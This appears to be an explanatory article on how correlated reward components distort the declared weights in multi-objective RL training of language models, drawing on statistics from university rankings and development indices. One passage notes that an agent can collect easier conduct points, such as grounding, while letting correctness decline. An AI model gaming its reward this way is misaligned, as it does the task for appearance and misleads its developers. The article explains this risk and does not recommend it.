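# Do the declared weights in a multi-part reward set a model's real trade-offs when the parts are correlated?

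## What is a weighted-sum reward, and what might its weights mean?

A weighted-sum reward is a single number that a developer builds by scoring a language model's response in several ways, such as for helpfulness, factual correctness, safety, layout or length, then multiplying each score by a fixed weight and adding the results. Training shifts the model towards responses with a high reward. The weights appear to state the developer's priorities. For example, weights of 0.60 on correctness and 0.20 on speed suggest that correctness counts three times as much. The trained model may not follow those priorities, and it is harder to tell whether it does when the scores tend to rise and fall together.

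### How a model learns from a reward

Language models now commonly go through three training steps, as Rame, Couairon and colleagues describe in *Rewarded soups* (2023). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model in this last step the *policy* and treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The model before this step is the *reference policy*.

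In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices and then scores answers in their place during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. A program can also produce scores, by checking whether a calculation is correct or whether code passes its tests, and the rest of the training loop stays the same.

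A reward model turns a response into a long list of internal numbers, and a small final layer, the *reward head*, turns that list into a score. One network can have several heads. *DuaShepherd* (2025), a reward model for mathematical reasoning, has one head for the correctness of the steps so far and another for their potential, both using the same internal state. It multiplies the two scores. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which concerns the quality of research questions, keeps the underlying language model frozen, trains a separate head for each objective, and adds the scores with equal weight. *Pragma-VL* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, describes helpfulness and harmlessness heads that feed a further head, which learns the combined score from data.

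A reward of 7 means little without knowing what other responses to the same prompt would have received. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, therefore samples several responses to each prompt. It calculates each response's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with larger changes for advantages further from zero.

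Many recipes also hold the policy near its starting point with a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy π then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where R is the reward, π_ref the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a 2026 course on post-training, gives the solution: the best policy takes each response's probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by exp(R/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that start out equally likely and whose rewards differ by 0.6. With β = 1 the better one ends up about 1.8 times as likely as the other; with β = 0.1, about 400 times.

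The penalty has recently become less common. Lambert reports that the recipes for GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 omit it. In a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert worked on, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final version sets β to zero. The reference policy still matters without the penalty because training starts from it, and Lambert cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting point.

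### One number from several scores

Write r_1, …, r_K for the separate scores, the *reward components*, and w_1, …, w_K for the multipliers that the developer declares, the *nominal weights*. The *scalarised reward* is

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K.$$

If J_k is the average of component k over the policy's responses, then the average of R is w_1 J_1 + … + w_K J_K, whether or not the components are correlated.

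Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case in *CorrGRPO*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 2,641 programming problems, and the reward for each Python program had seven components.

| Component | Weight | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.05 | The response follows the required code format |
| Syntax | 0.05 | The code is valid Python |
| Compilation | 0.05 | The code compiles, which requires valid syntax |
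| Running | 0.25 | The program runs without errors, which requires compilation |
| Passing | 0.60 | The program passes every test, which requires running |
| Structure | 0.30 | From 0 to 1, for resemblance to the reference solution's syntax tree |
| Efficiency | 0.20 | From 0 to 1, for time saved against the reference solution, and only if every test passes |

The first five components are all-or-nothing. Efficiency is a *gated reward*, which is given only when another condition is met, in this case a full pass. A correct program that takes half the reference time scores 0.5 on efficiency, which adds 0.10 to the total.

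The weights sum to 1.50, so passing the tests holds 40% of the declared weight, but the table does not show which total scores are possible. A response whose code does not parse can score at most 0.05. A well-formatted program that runs but fails one test earns 0.40, and one that passes every test at the reference speed earns 1.00, each plus up to 0.30 for resembling the reference. No program can trade running for passing at the declared ratio of 0.25 to 0.60, because a program that does not run cannot pass.

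Developers often describe such weights as priorities. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025), which trains models to reason within a length budget, adds scores for correctness, length and format and presents the three weights as "controlling the relative importance" of each. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training an agent that uses tools, says its own five-part sum "describes a good agent without requiring one." The correctness term has weight 1.00, but the agent earns points for grounding (relying on retrieved material) whether or not its answer is right. If points for good conduct are easier to earn than the point for a right answer, the model can pursue the easier points and let correctness decline.

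A more cautious developer could train once for each of many weightings and compare the results. Rame and colleagues did this for news summaries with two reward models, one focused on completeness and one on factuality, weighted 1 − μ and μ for values of μ between 0 and 1. The runs trace out an approximate *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes at which neither score can rise without the other falling. Each point requires a full training run, and the grid of weightings has to be fine because small changes in preference can require quite different solutions. Developers usually fix the trade-off before training instead, so they rely on what they take the weights to mean.

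### Variance, covariance and correlation

Suppose a model writes four responses to one prompt, and two components, helpfulness and correctness, each have weight 1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Total | Total minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 5 | −2.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | −3.5 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 11 | +3.5 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 10 | +2.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |

The last column is the advantage before any rescaling. The *variance* of a component is the average squared difference between its scores and their mean, which is 1.25 for helpfulness and 5 for correctness. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so correctness scores are spread twice as widely as helpfulness scores. To get the *covariance*, we multiply each response's difference from the helpfulness mean by its difference from the correctness mean, then average the four products. The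 covariance here is 1.5, which is positive because the more helpful responses also tend to be more correct.

Covariance depends on units, so marking correctness out of 100 instead of 10 would multiply it by ten. Dividing it by both standard deviations removes the units and gives the *correlation*, which lies between −1 and 1 and is 0.6 here. With more than two components, a *covariance matrix*, written Σ, lists every variance and pairwise covariance. If all the components have been rescaled to a variance of 1, Σ is the correlation matrix.

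The variance of a weighted sum depends partly on the covariance between its components. In the table, the total's variance is 9.25, of which 1.25 + 5 comes from the components' own variances and 2 × 1.5 from their covariance. Hu and colleagues point out that GRPO uses this same sum of variances and covariances whenever it divides a summed reward by the group's standard deviation.

The correlation between two reward components can change with the set of responses it is measured over. Suppose an easy prompt has two responses that score (9, 7) and (7, 9), and a hard prompt has two that score (3, 1) and (1, 3). Within each prompt the correlation is −1, because the response that scores higher on the first component scores lower on the second. Across all four responses the correlation is +0.8, because both scores are higher on the easy prompt. For an algorithm that compares responses only with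 others to the same prompt, the relevant correlation is −1. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026) measured correlations over batches of eight prompts, so they warn that their figures do not describe the correlation within a prompt.

Training also changes the set of responses, since the model starts to write different ones. In one 500-step run on tool use, Olaleye and colleagues' running estimate of the correlation between accuracy and format ranged from 0.53 to 0.87. In a version of Hu and colleagues' coding experiment with only the running and passing components, the share of programs that ran levelled off at 0.92 to 0.96 after about 100 steps, while the share that passed kept climbing from roughly 0.36 to 0.54. If we take the running share as 0.94 and apply their formula for the correlation of two such linked all-or-nothing scores to these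 overall rates, the correlation is about 0.19 at the start of that climb and 0.27 at the end. A correlation measured on the reference policy's responses may therefore be out of date well before training finishes.

### Three readings of a weight

The same arithmetic produces *composite indicators*, the indices that rank countries or universities by a weighted average of several measurements. The 2008 Shanghai ranking of universities gave 20% each to staff who had won Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals, highly cited researchers, papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and indexed articles, and 10% each to alumni who had won those awards and performance relative to size. That year's *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking gave 40% to a survey of academics and 10% to a survey of recruiters. Statisticians have argued for years over what such percentages mean, and the same argument applies to rewards.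 A large difference is that training on a reward changes the responses it will score next, while an index scores universities on records that already exist.

In *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, presented at the 2011 World Statistical Congress, Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo reported that most practitioners take a weight in a sum to set an *exchange rate*, meaning that the ratio of two weights fixes how much of one component makes up for the loss of a unit of another. In the code reward, a rise of 0.5 in the structure score adds 0.15 to the total, which offsets a fall of 0.75 in the efficiency score. This rate holds for any two responses, however the components are correlated. But it may be of little practical use when a component hardly varies because, as Saltelli and colleagues note, hardly anyone can then achieve a unit increase in that component.

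People who publish or read an index tend to want something else, a *share of influence*. If a component has half the weight, they expect it to account for about half of the differences in the total. A voting rule that goes back to Condorcet comes closer to this idea than a sum does: compare two universities and give each indicator's entire weight to whichever one scores higher on it, however small the gap. In a sum, the size of the gap counts, and so influence depends on the variances and covariances too. One simple way to divide it is by each component's covariance with the total, which in the table of four responses is 2.75 for helpfulness and 6.5 for correctness. Equal weights thus come with a split of 30% to 70%. (Statisticians generally prefer a related measure, the main effect.)

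A weight might also apply to *the part of each component that it does not share with the others*. Olaleye and colleagues read weights this way, on the intuition that a weight of 0.3 on length "should not be inflated because length moves with accuracy." To make this precise, they use *whitening*, a linear transformation that turns correlated scores into uncorrelated ones with variance 1. They choose the version that keeps each new score as close as possible to its original. Any weighted sum of the old scores is also a weighted sum of the new ones, with different weights. For the four responses above, the plain sum of helpfulness and correctness gives the two uncorrelated scores weights of about 1.77 and 2.47.

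So one reward, with weights of 1 and 1, has three descriptions:

| Reading of the weights | Helpfulness : correctness |
|---|---|
| Exchange rate | 1 : 1 |
| Share of influence, by covariance with the total | 1 : 2.4 |
| Weight on the uncorrelated scores | 1 : 1.4 |

All three ratios are correct. The exchange rate would stay at 1 : 1 for any other set of responses, while the other two would change with the variances and the correlation. Whether the weights work, and whether correlation is a fault to correct, can therefore depend on the reading. Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method, writing that correlation needs no correction if the developer means the weights to apply to the raw scores.

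## How do statisticians measure what the weights in an index really do?

Statisticians who audit a composite indicator use the published weights and data to estimate how much of the variation in the final scores is associated with each component. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli set out a method for this in *Ratings and rankings* (2011), published in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 2013. They were responding to how developers choose weights. In "budget allocation", for example, experts divide 100 tokens among the components, giving more to those they consider more important. This procedure does not account for how widely each component varies or how closely it correlates with the others.

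### The main effect

Let y be the index and x_1, …, x_K its components, so that y = w_1 x_1 + … + w_K x_K. Suppose we look only at universities with the same citation score. Their index scores will usually differ less than those of universities in general, because one source of difference has gone. The variance that remains, averaged over all the values the citation score takes, is E[Var(y | x_k)]. A standard identity splits the total variance into this remainder and the part that disappeared:

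$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid x_k]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x_k)].$$

The *main effect* is the part that disappeared, as a fraction of the whole:

$$S_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[y \mid x_k])}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

Karl Pearson introduced this quantity in 1905 as the correlation ratio. It is 0 if the average index score is the same at every level of the component, and 1 if the component alone determines the index score.

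The expression E[y | x_k] is a function of x_k, namely the average index score among units with that component score. If the function is a straight line, its slope is cov(y, x_k)/Var(x_k), and the variance along the line is the slope squared times Var(x_k). Dividing by Var(y) gives

$$S_k = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(y, x_k)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x_k)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \mathrm{corr}(y, x_k)^2.$$

The main effect of a component also depends on the weights of all the other components it correlates with, because cov(y, x_k) = w_1 σ_k1 + … + w_K σ_kK, where σ_kj is the covariance of components k and j. For the four responses scored earlier on helpfulness and correctness, with weights of 1 and 1, the straight-line main effects are 0.65 and 0.91. They add up to more than 1 because fixing either component removes the variance the two share, so both effects include it.

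Even when the index is a plain weighted sum, a straight line can poorly describe how it varies with one component. The average of the index y at a given x_k is w_k x_k plus the weighted averages of the other components at that x_k, and those averages may not change linearly with x_k. For example, if life expectancy climbs steeply with income among poor countries and levels off among rich ones, a plot of the index against income will bend too. If the relation is U-shaped, the correlation can be zero even though the main effect is large.

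Paruolo and colleagues therefore fit a curve. At each point they run a small regression in which nearby units count more than distant ones, and a bandwidth sets how quickly a unit's influence fades with distance. A very wide bandwidth reproduces the ordinary straight line, while a very narrow one makes the curve pass through almost every point, which pushes the main effect towards 1 whatever the data. Among the four responses above, each helpfulness score occurs only once, so a curve through every point would give a main effect of exactly 1. Cross-validation, one of their two ways of choosing the bandwidth, tests how well the curve predicts each unit when fitted to the rest.

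Their tests rejected a straight line for all four components of the 2009 Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries, and for none of the five in the Index of African Governance. The African index covers only about 50 countries, so the choice of bandwidth matters a good deal. The main effect of its "participation and human rights" component was 0.63 when cross-validation set the bandwidth, but ranged from 0.43 to 1.00 over the bandwidths they tried. In *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017) switched to Gaussian processes and penalised splines. Gaussian processes are a form of curve fitting that supplies confidence intervals, and penalised splines are quick enough for indices covering thousands of units.

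### A dean's index

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university dean who wants to give equal importance to publications, teaching and administration, and so takes the plain average of three scores.

In the first version the scores are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while teaching and administration each have a variance of 1. The variance of the average is (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1. The main effect is 7/9 (0.78) for publications and 1/9 (0.11) each for teaching and administration. (Paruolo and colleagues print 1/63 for the last two, which is a slip, because by their own formula the main effects of uncorrelated components sum to 1.) Staff who publish a lot will rank highest almost regardless of their teaching.

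The dean can fix this by *standardising* the scores, which means rescaling each component to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Most index builders instead set the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. This makes the ranges equal, but the variances can still differ, because one component may have most units bunched in the middle while another has them spread out to the ends.

In the second version the dean has standardised everything. Publications are uncorrelated with the other two scores, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The variance of the average is now (3 + 2 × 0.7)/9 = 4.4/9. Publications have a covariance of 1/3 with the average, while teaching has (1 + 0.7)/3, because people who score well on teaching tend to bring a good administration score with them. The main effects follow:

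| Component | Weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 1/3 | 1/4.4 = 0.227 |
| Teaching | 1/3 | 1.7²/4.4 = 0.657 |
| Administration | 1/3 | 1.7²/4.4 = 0.657 |

Teaching has almost three times the main effect of publications, even though the two have the same weight and the same variance.

Whether the complaint is fair depends on what the teaching and administration scores measure, which their correlation of 0.7 can't show. If both measure the same diligence, the dean has counted diligence twice. If they measure separate duties, a colleague who does both well has earned both sets of points, and the formula works as it should.

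### Covariance shares

The covariance shares worked out earlier for helpfulness and correctness come from psychometrics. Stanley and Wang introduced them in 1968 as *effective weights*:

$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(y,\, w_k x_k)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

These shares always add up to 1, which makes them convenient for dividing up influence. For the dean's correlated scores, they are 0.227 for publications and 0.386 for each of the other two. Teaching has 1.7 times the influence of publications on this measure, compared with 2.9 times on the main effect. The ratios differ because the main effect squares the covariance.

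Paruolo and colleagues object that an effective weight can be negative, so it cannot be a share of the variance, and that it captures only linear relations. For example, if two standardised components have a correlation of −0.8 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their covariance shares are 1.21 and −0.21, and a share of −21% is hard to interpret. Their main effects are 0.97 and 0.46.

But the index tends to *fall* as the second component rises, because units that do well on that component usually do badly on the one with four times the weight. The covariance share is negative for this reason, but the main effect of 0.46 doesn't show the direction because squaring removes the sign. An audit that reports main effects should also report which way each curve slopes.

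### University rankings and the Human Development Index

Paruolo and colleagues applied the method to six published indices. The table gives their cross-validation estimates for two, the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* ranking and the 2009 Human Development Index. The last column shows the main effects rescaled to sum to 100% within each index, apart from rounding.

| Component | Declared weight | Main effect | Rescaled |
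|---|---|---|---|
| **Times Higher Education ranking** | | | |
| Survey of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Survey of recruiters | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
| Staff per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Citations per staff member | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |
| **Human Development Index** | | | |
| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 | 25% |
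| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 | 24% |
| Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 | 25% |
| GDP per person | 33% | 0.84 | 26% |

The survey of recruiters has more than twice its declared share. In the Human Development Index, the weights differ by a factor of three, but the main effects are nearly equal. Its four components correlate with one another at 0.70 to 0.81, so each ranks the countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues conclude that the index's weights "are little more than cosmetic". They allow that the developers may have chosen unequal weights to get equal influence, though the index's documentation does not say so.

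The Shanghai ranking lies in between. Its components have an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.24 for the *Times Higher Education* components. After rescaling, the two components with a declared weight of 10% have a measured importance of 14% and 17%, and the four with a declared weight of 20% have between 15% and 19%, so the two tiers the developers intended nearly disappear.

To compare indices, Paruolo and colleagues sum up the mismatch in a single number. They take the component with the largest weight as the reference, call it component 1, and find the worst gap between the relative weights and the relative main effects:

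$$d_m = \max_k \left| \frac{w_k}{w_1} - \frac{S_k}{S_1} \right|.$$

In the 2009 Human Development Index, enrolment has a third of GDP's weight but 0.96 times GDP's main effect, so d_m is the difference, 0.63. For the other indices, d_m is 0.36 for the Shanghai ranking, 0.42 for *Times Higher Education*, 0.34 for the Index of African Governance, 0.91 for the Sustainable Society Index and 0.07 for the 2010 Human Development Index.

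At one extreme, the Sustainable Society Index gives "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" 2/7 of the weight each, but their main effects are 0.64 and 0.06. Some of the index's components have strongly negative correlations, down to −0.62, so a country's losses on one tend to cancel its gains on another. At the other extreme, the 2010 Human Development Index weights health, education and income equally, and their main effects are 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90. Its developers had switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, but Paruolo and colleagues found that an arithmetic mean would have been just as balanced, since the components have similar variances and covariances. Strong correlation therefore does not by itself make equally weighted components unequal in influence. The dean's index was unbalanced because two of its components were correlated with each other but not with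 the third.

Some choices of bandwidth would reverse Paruolo and colleagues' judgment that the Shanghai ranking is more faithful to its declared weights than the *Times Higher Education* one. Across the bandwidths they tried, d_m runs from 0.26 to 0.50 for Shanghai and from 0.29 to 0.55 for *Times Higher Education*.

There is a deeper difficulty with d_m, which is that it compares weights with squares. If the components are standardised and uncorrelated, then

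$$S_k = \frac{w_k^2}{w_1^2 + \dots + w_K^2},$$

and a component with half the weight of another has a quarter of its main effect. An index like that would have a d_m of 0.25 with no correlation and no inequality of variance to blame. Paruolo and colleagues acknowledge that the main effect is quadratic in the weights and defend the comparison as a pragmatic one, since developers do state their targets as plain ratios.

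When components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their main effects are proportional to the squares of their weights, which changes how we should read the results. In the *Times Higher Education* ranking, staff per student has half the weight of the survey of academics and 0.26 of its main effect, almost exactly the quarter that squaring alone would produce, although they report that it matters much less than its 20% weight implies. Squaring strengthens their finding about recruiters. The recruiter survey has a quarter of the weight of the academic one, so we would expect a sixteenth of its main effect, but the measured figure is two-thirds. In the 2009 Human Development Index, we would expect enrolment to have a ninth of the main effect of GDP, but its effect is nearly as large.

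A simple remedy is to compare the weights with the unsquared correlations, which are proportional to the weights when the components are standardised and uncorrelated. On that scale, and still relative to the survey of academics, staff per student scores 0.51 against a declared 0.50, and the recruiters score 0.82 against 0.25. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, instead tell developers who think in shares of variance to use the square roots of those shares as weights.

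### Working back from influence to weights

If the declared weights don't give each part its intended influence, a developer might look for weights that do. Paruolo and colleagues call this the *inverse problem* and solve it for the linear case.

Let z_k² be the main effect that the developer wants for component k, relative to component 1. Since S_k is proportional to cov(y, x_k)²/σ_kk, the target is met if the covariances cov(y, x_k) are in proportion to

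$$g_k = z_k \sqrt{\sigma_{kk}/\sigma_{11}}.$$

Those covariances are the entries of the vector Σw, the covariance matrix times the weights (a product that also turns up in the theory of optimised policies). So Σw has to be a multiple of g, and inverting the matrix gives the answer:

$$w^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1} g}{\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1} g}.$$

The denominator makes the weights sum to 1. The dean wants three equal main effects, so the weights are 0.46 for publications and 0.27 each for teaching and administration.

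This is the only solution in which the index rises with every component, and it may contain negative weights. Two standardised components with correlation ρ show why. If the second has a weight of zero, the index is just the first component, but the second still correlates with it at ρ, so its main effect is ρ² times that of the first. If ρ is positive, any positive weight on the second component raises that ratio. With a correlation of 0.8, the second component therefore has at least 64% of the influence of the first unless its weight is negative. Reducing that to 50% requires weights of about 1.27 and −0.27, which would lower a country's score for doing well on the second component.

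So when w* has a negative entry, no set of non-negative weights can reach the target. Paruolo and colleagues found negative entries for four of the five indices on which they tried the formula. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, which had the largest discrepancy. There, giving equal influence to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" requires weights of 0.16 and 0.41. A large mismatch can therefore be fixed by changing the weights in some cases, while a smaller one may not be fixable if the index's components all move together.

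Beauducel and Kock arrive at the same algebra for standardised components. Their "purely analytic composite" multiplies the scores by the inverse of the correlation matrix and then by the desired weights, which makes each component's correlation with the total proportional to its weight. They tested it on simulated data with five components. Two had double weight, so their squared correlations with the total should have been four times those of the other three. The ordinary weighted sum achieved this when the correlations between components barely varied (standard deviation 0.01), but not when they varied more (standard deviation 0.23). Their composite achieved it throughout.

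They propose applying the method to exchange-traded funds. A fund with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds rarely splits its risk 60 to 40, and an investor may care more about the risk. The method suits this case because the investor bears the variance of the total. In a ranking of countries, it is harder to say who bears the variance. The multipliers can also turn negative, for the reason given earlier.

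### How much of the influence is a component's own

Becker and colleagues, who include two of the three who wrote *Ratings and rankings*, split each main effect into two parts:

$$S_k = S_k^u + S_k^c.$$

The first is the uncorrelated part. To find it, they regress component k on all the other components and keep the residual, the portion that the regression does not explain. They then fit a curve of the index against that residual and calculate the fraction of the index's variance that the curve explains. They subtract this fraction from S_k to get the correlated part.

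For a weighted sum and straight-line fits, the first part has a simple form. The residual is uncorrelated with all the other components, so it affects the index only through its own weight. If the other components predict a fraction R_k² of the variance of component k, then

$$S_k^u = \frac{w_k^2\, \sigma_{kk}\,(1 - R_k^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

In the dean's index, administration predicts 49% of the variance in teaching, so the uncorrelated part of teaching's main effect is 0.51/4.4, or 0.116. The other 0.541 comes through the correlation. The main effect of publications, 0.227, is entirely uncorrelated. Becker and colleagues advise that changing a component's weight may do very little when the correlated part makes up nearly all of its main effect.

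They also solve the inverse problem numerically, which lets the fitted relations be curves. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the main effects, rescaled to sum to 1, are as close as possible to the declared weights. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find a solution, and a solution may not be unique, but it found one in all three of their cases.

The Resource Governance Index rates 58 countries on how openly they manage oil, gas and minerals. The correlations between its four components range from 0.41 to 0.82, and for each component the correlated part of the main effect is larger than the uncorrelated part. The table gives the declared weights, the rescaled main effects they produce, and the weights that would make the main effects match the declared weights.

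| Component | Declared weight | Rescaled main effect | Required weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional and legal setting | 0.20 | 0.209 | 0.12 |
| Reporting practices | 0.40 | 0.303 | 1.30 |
| Safeguards and quality controls | 0.20 | 0.276 | −0.46 |
| Enabling environment | 0.20 | 0.211 | 0.05 |

Nobody would publish an index that lowered a country's score for having better safeguards. When Becker and colleagues ruled out negative weights, the algorithm put almost all the weight on reporting practices and zero on the other three components. The rescaled main effects were 0.187, 0.372, 0.255 and 0.185, so safeguards had about a quarter of the measured influence despite having zero weight.

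Becker and colleagues infer that the index could drop three of its four components, because the fourth, reporting practices, carries most of the information in the set. Weighting the index this way may be reasonable for summarising the data, but it is a poor way to reward anyone, because a country that strengthened its safeguards would gain nothing. The components also differ enough that the change would alter the rankings, with South Africa falling 31 places and Algeria rising 18. Becker and colleagues warn against applying optimised weights blindly and recommend using them as a diagnostic.

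The Good Country Index rates 125 countries on what they contribute to the rest of the world, using seven equally weighted components. One of them, "International peace and security", is negatively correlated with the other six. Its rescaled main effect is 0.017, against a target of 0.143, and the fitted curve slopes slightly downwards, so more peaceful countries tend to rank a little lower. Giving all seven components equal influence would require a negative weight for peace. Culture would also need a negative weight, because its strong correlations with science (0.78) and world order (0.65) already give it too much influence. If negative weights are ruled out, the weights for culture, peace and world order all end up at or near zero. The influence of peace then rises only to 0.055, while that of the other six components falls between 0.149 and 0.163. With these weights, Sudan would climb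 86 places and South Africa would drop 67.

The third case, the Water Retention Index, scores 4,789 European drainage basins on how well the land holds water. Its five components are only weakly correlated, but equal weights still give them unequal influence because the components have skewed and uneven distributions.

| Component | Declared weight | Rescaled main effect | Required weight |
|---|---|---|---|
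| Interception by vegetation | 0.20 | 0.231 | 0.17 |
| Percolation to groundwater | 0.20 | 0.096 | 0.29 |
| Slope | 0.20 | 0.313 | 0.10 |
| Soil moisture | 0.20 | 0.238 | 0.14 |
| Surface water | 0.20 | 0.122 | 0.28 |

All the required weights are positive, and they bring every main effect to 0.200. Re-weighting works as intended when correlation is weak, but when it is strong, the formula often returns weights that a developer couldn't use.

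### Importance or exchange rate?

All of this assumes that a weight should match a component's influence on the scores. Munda and Nardo (2005) reject that assumption in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*. They argue that the weights in a sum are only exchange rates between components, so it is a mistake to interpret them as measures of importance.

They point out that an exchange rate depends on units and importance does not. Suppose a government would accept the loss of one percentage point of protected species in return for €100 million of GDP. With GDP in euros, the weight on species must be 100 million times the weight on GDP. If we measure GDP per person instead, and the same bargain comes to €100 per person, the ratio drops to 100, even though the government's view of the relative importance of wildlife and income has not changed. Dividing each score by the highest one doesn't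 solve the problem, because the exchange rate then depends on how rich the richest country is. In their example, €100 million is 0.1% of the largest GDP, while €100 is about 0.3% of the largest GDP per person.

Munda and Nardo recommend choosing weights by the *trade-off method*. An expert considers two countries that differ on only two components and adjusts one score until the countries seem equally good. If a rise of 5 points in health exactly makes up for a fall of 10 in education, health must have twice the weight of education. An index with K components needs K − 1 such judgements, plus the condition that the weights sum to 1. The method does not use variances or correlations. It is also much harder work than handing out tokens, and Munda and Nardo think this is the main reason practitioners avoid it.

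They argue that developers who want weights to express importance should replace the weighted sum with a voting rule like Condorcet's, which ignores the size of the gap between two scores. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference by comparing 17 methods on ten invented countries. One country had the worst score on both environmental measures. Most methods that use the size of the gaps ranked it ninth or tenth, but two voting rules ranked it sixth because it beat many of the others on health, education and income.

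Paruolo and colleagues agree that the weights in a sum are exchange rates, but they reply that developers do not choose them as exchange rates and readers do not interpret them that way. Munda and Nardo themselves quote OECD guidance from 2003 under which developers should give more weight to the components they consider more significant. If a ranking's publisher announces that recruiters count for 10%, auditors can reasonably test that claim as the public will understand it.

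The argument continues. *Applying Data Driven Decision Making to rank Vocational and Educational Training Programs* (2024) uses main effects as the "effective weights" of its criteria, on the grounds that the weights experts set rarely match the criteria's real influence on the ranking. Beauducel and Kock find it hard to see why anyone with reasons for a set of weights would let correlations alter the weights' effect. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues hold the exchange-rate view and classify the weighted sum as "fully compensatory" because it lets a country offset any deficit at a fixed rate.

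Other researchers derive the weights from the data. Ceriani, Gigliarano and Verme (2025) list this as one of four options for measuring anything with several dimensions, along with equal weights, weights based on a value judgement, and a dashboard that leaves the dimensions separate. A common data-driven technique is principal component analysis, which picks the weighted combination that varies most. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues object that the developer wanted to know what matters most, and this technique finds what varies most. In their example, it gave negative weights to both environmental measures and gave the top rank to the country that was worst on both.

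A similar objection applies to main effects, which also depend on how much each component varies in the data. If every country had a literacy rate of about 99%, literacy would have a main effect close to zero in any index. But if one country's literacy rate then fell, its score would still drop by the full amount set by literacy's weight. A low main effect may mean that a component is unimportant in the formula, or only that no country currently does badly on it.

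The distinction matters most to someone who wants to raise a score. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that a country or university could use main effects to decide which components to work on, because main effects take correlations into account. This works only if improving one component also improves the correlated ones. The recruiter survey has a large main effect because universities that recruiters admire also tend to do well on other measures. But if a university wins over recruiters with an advertising campaign and changes nothing else, its weighted average rises only by the survey's declared weight, 0.10 of a point for each point gained on the survey.

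## What do correlated rewards do to an optimised policy in theory?

Changing a weight in a university ranking changes the scores but not the universities, while changing a weight in a reward changes the model that training produces. But if training reaches the optimum under a KL penalty, the size of that change depends on the same variances and covariances that determine a component's influence on an index. This follows from textbook results on *exponential tilting*, which means multiplying a probability distribution by an exponential and rescaling it.

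### How the best policy responds to a weight

Write w·r for the weighted sum w_1 r_1 + … + w_K r_K. For a prompt x, the best policy gives response y the probability

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(w \cdot r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, give an equivalent recipe for weights that sum to 1. Train a separate optimal policy for each component, raise its probabilities to the power of that component's weight, multiply the results together and rescale.

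If we raise w_j slightly, the logarithm of each response's probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_w(y \mid x)}{\partial w_j} = \frac{r_j(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[r_j \mid x]}{\beta}.$$

The subtracted average comes from Z(x). Responses that beat the prompt's average on component j become more likely, and the others less likely. To find the effect on J_k, the average score on component k, we multiply this rate by r_k and average over responses and then over prompts:

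$$\frac{\partial J_k}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}(r_k, r_j \mid x)\big].$$

A component's covariance with itself is its variance, which cannot be negative. Raising a weight therefore never lowers the average of the component it multiplies, as long as β and the other weights stay fixed. The average of any other component rises if its covariance with that component is positive and falls if it is negative.

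These are covariances within each prompt. Adding two points to the reward for every response to an easy prompt has no effect on the policy, because Z(x) cancels the addition. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard prompt, raising the weight on either component would lower the score on the other, even though the two are positively correlated across all the responses.

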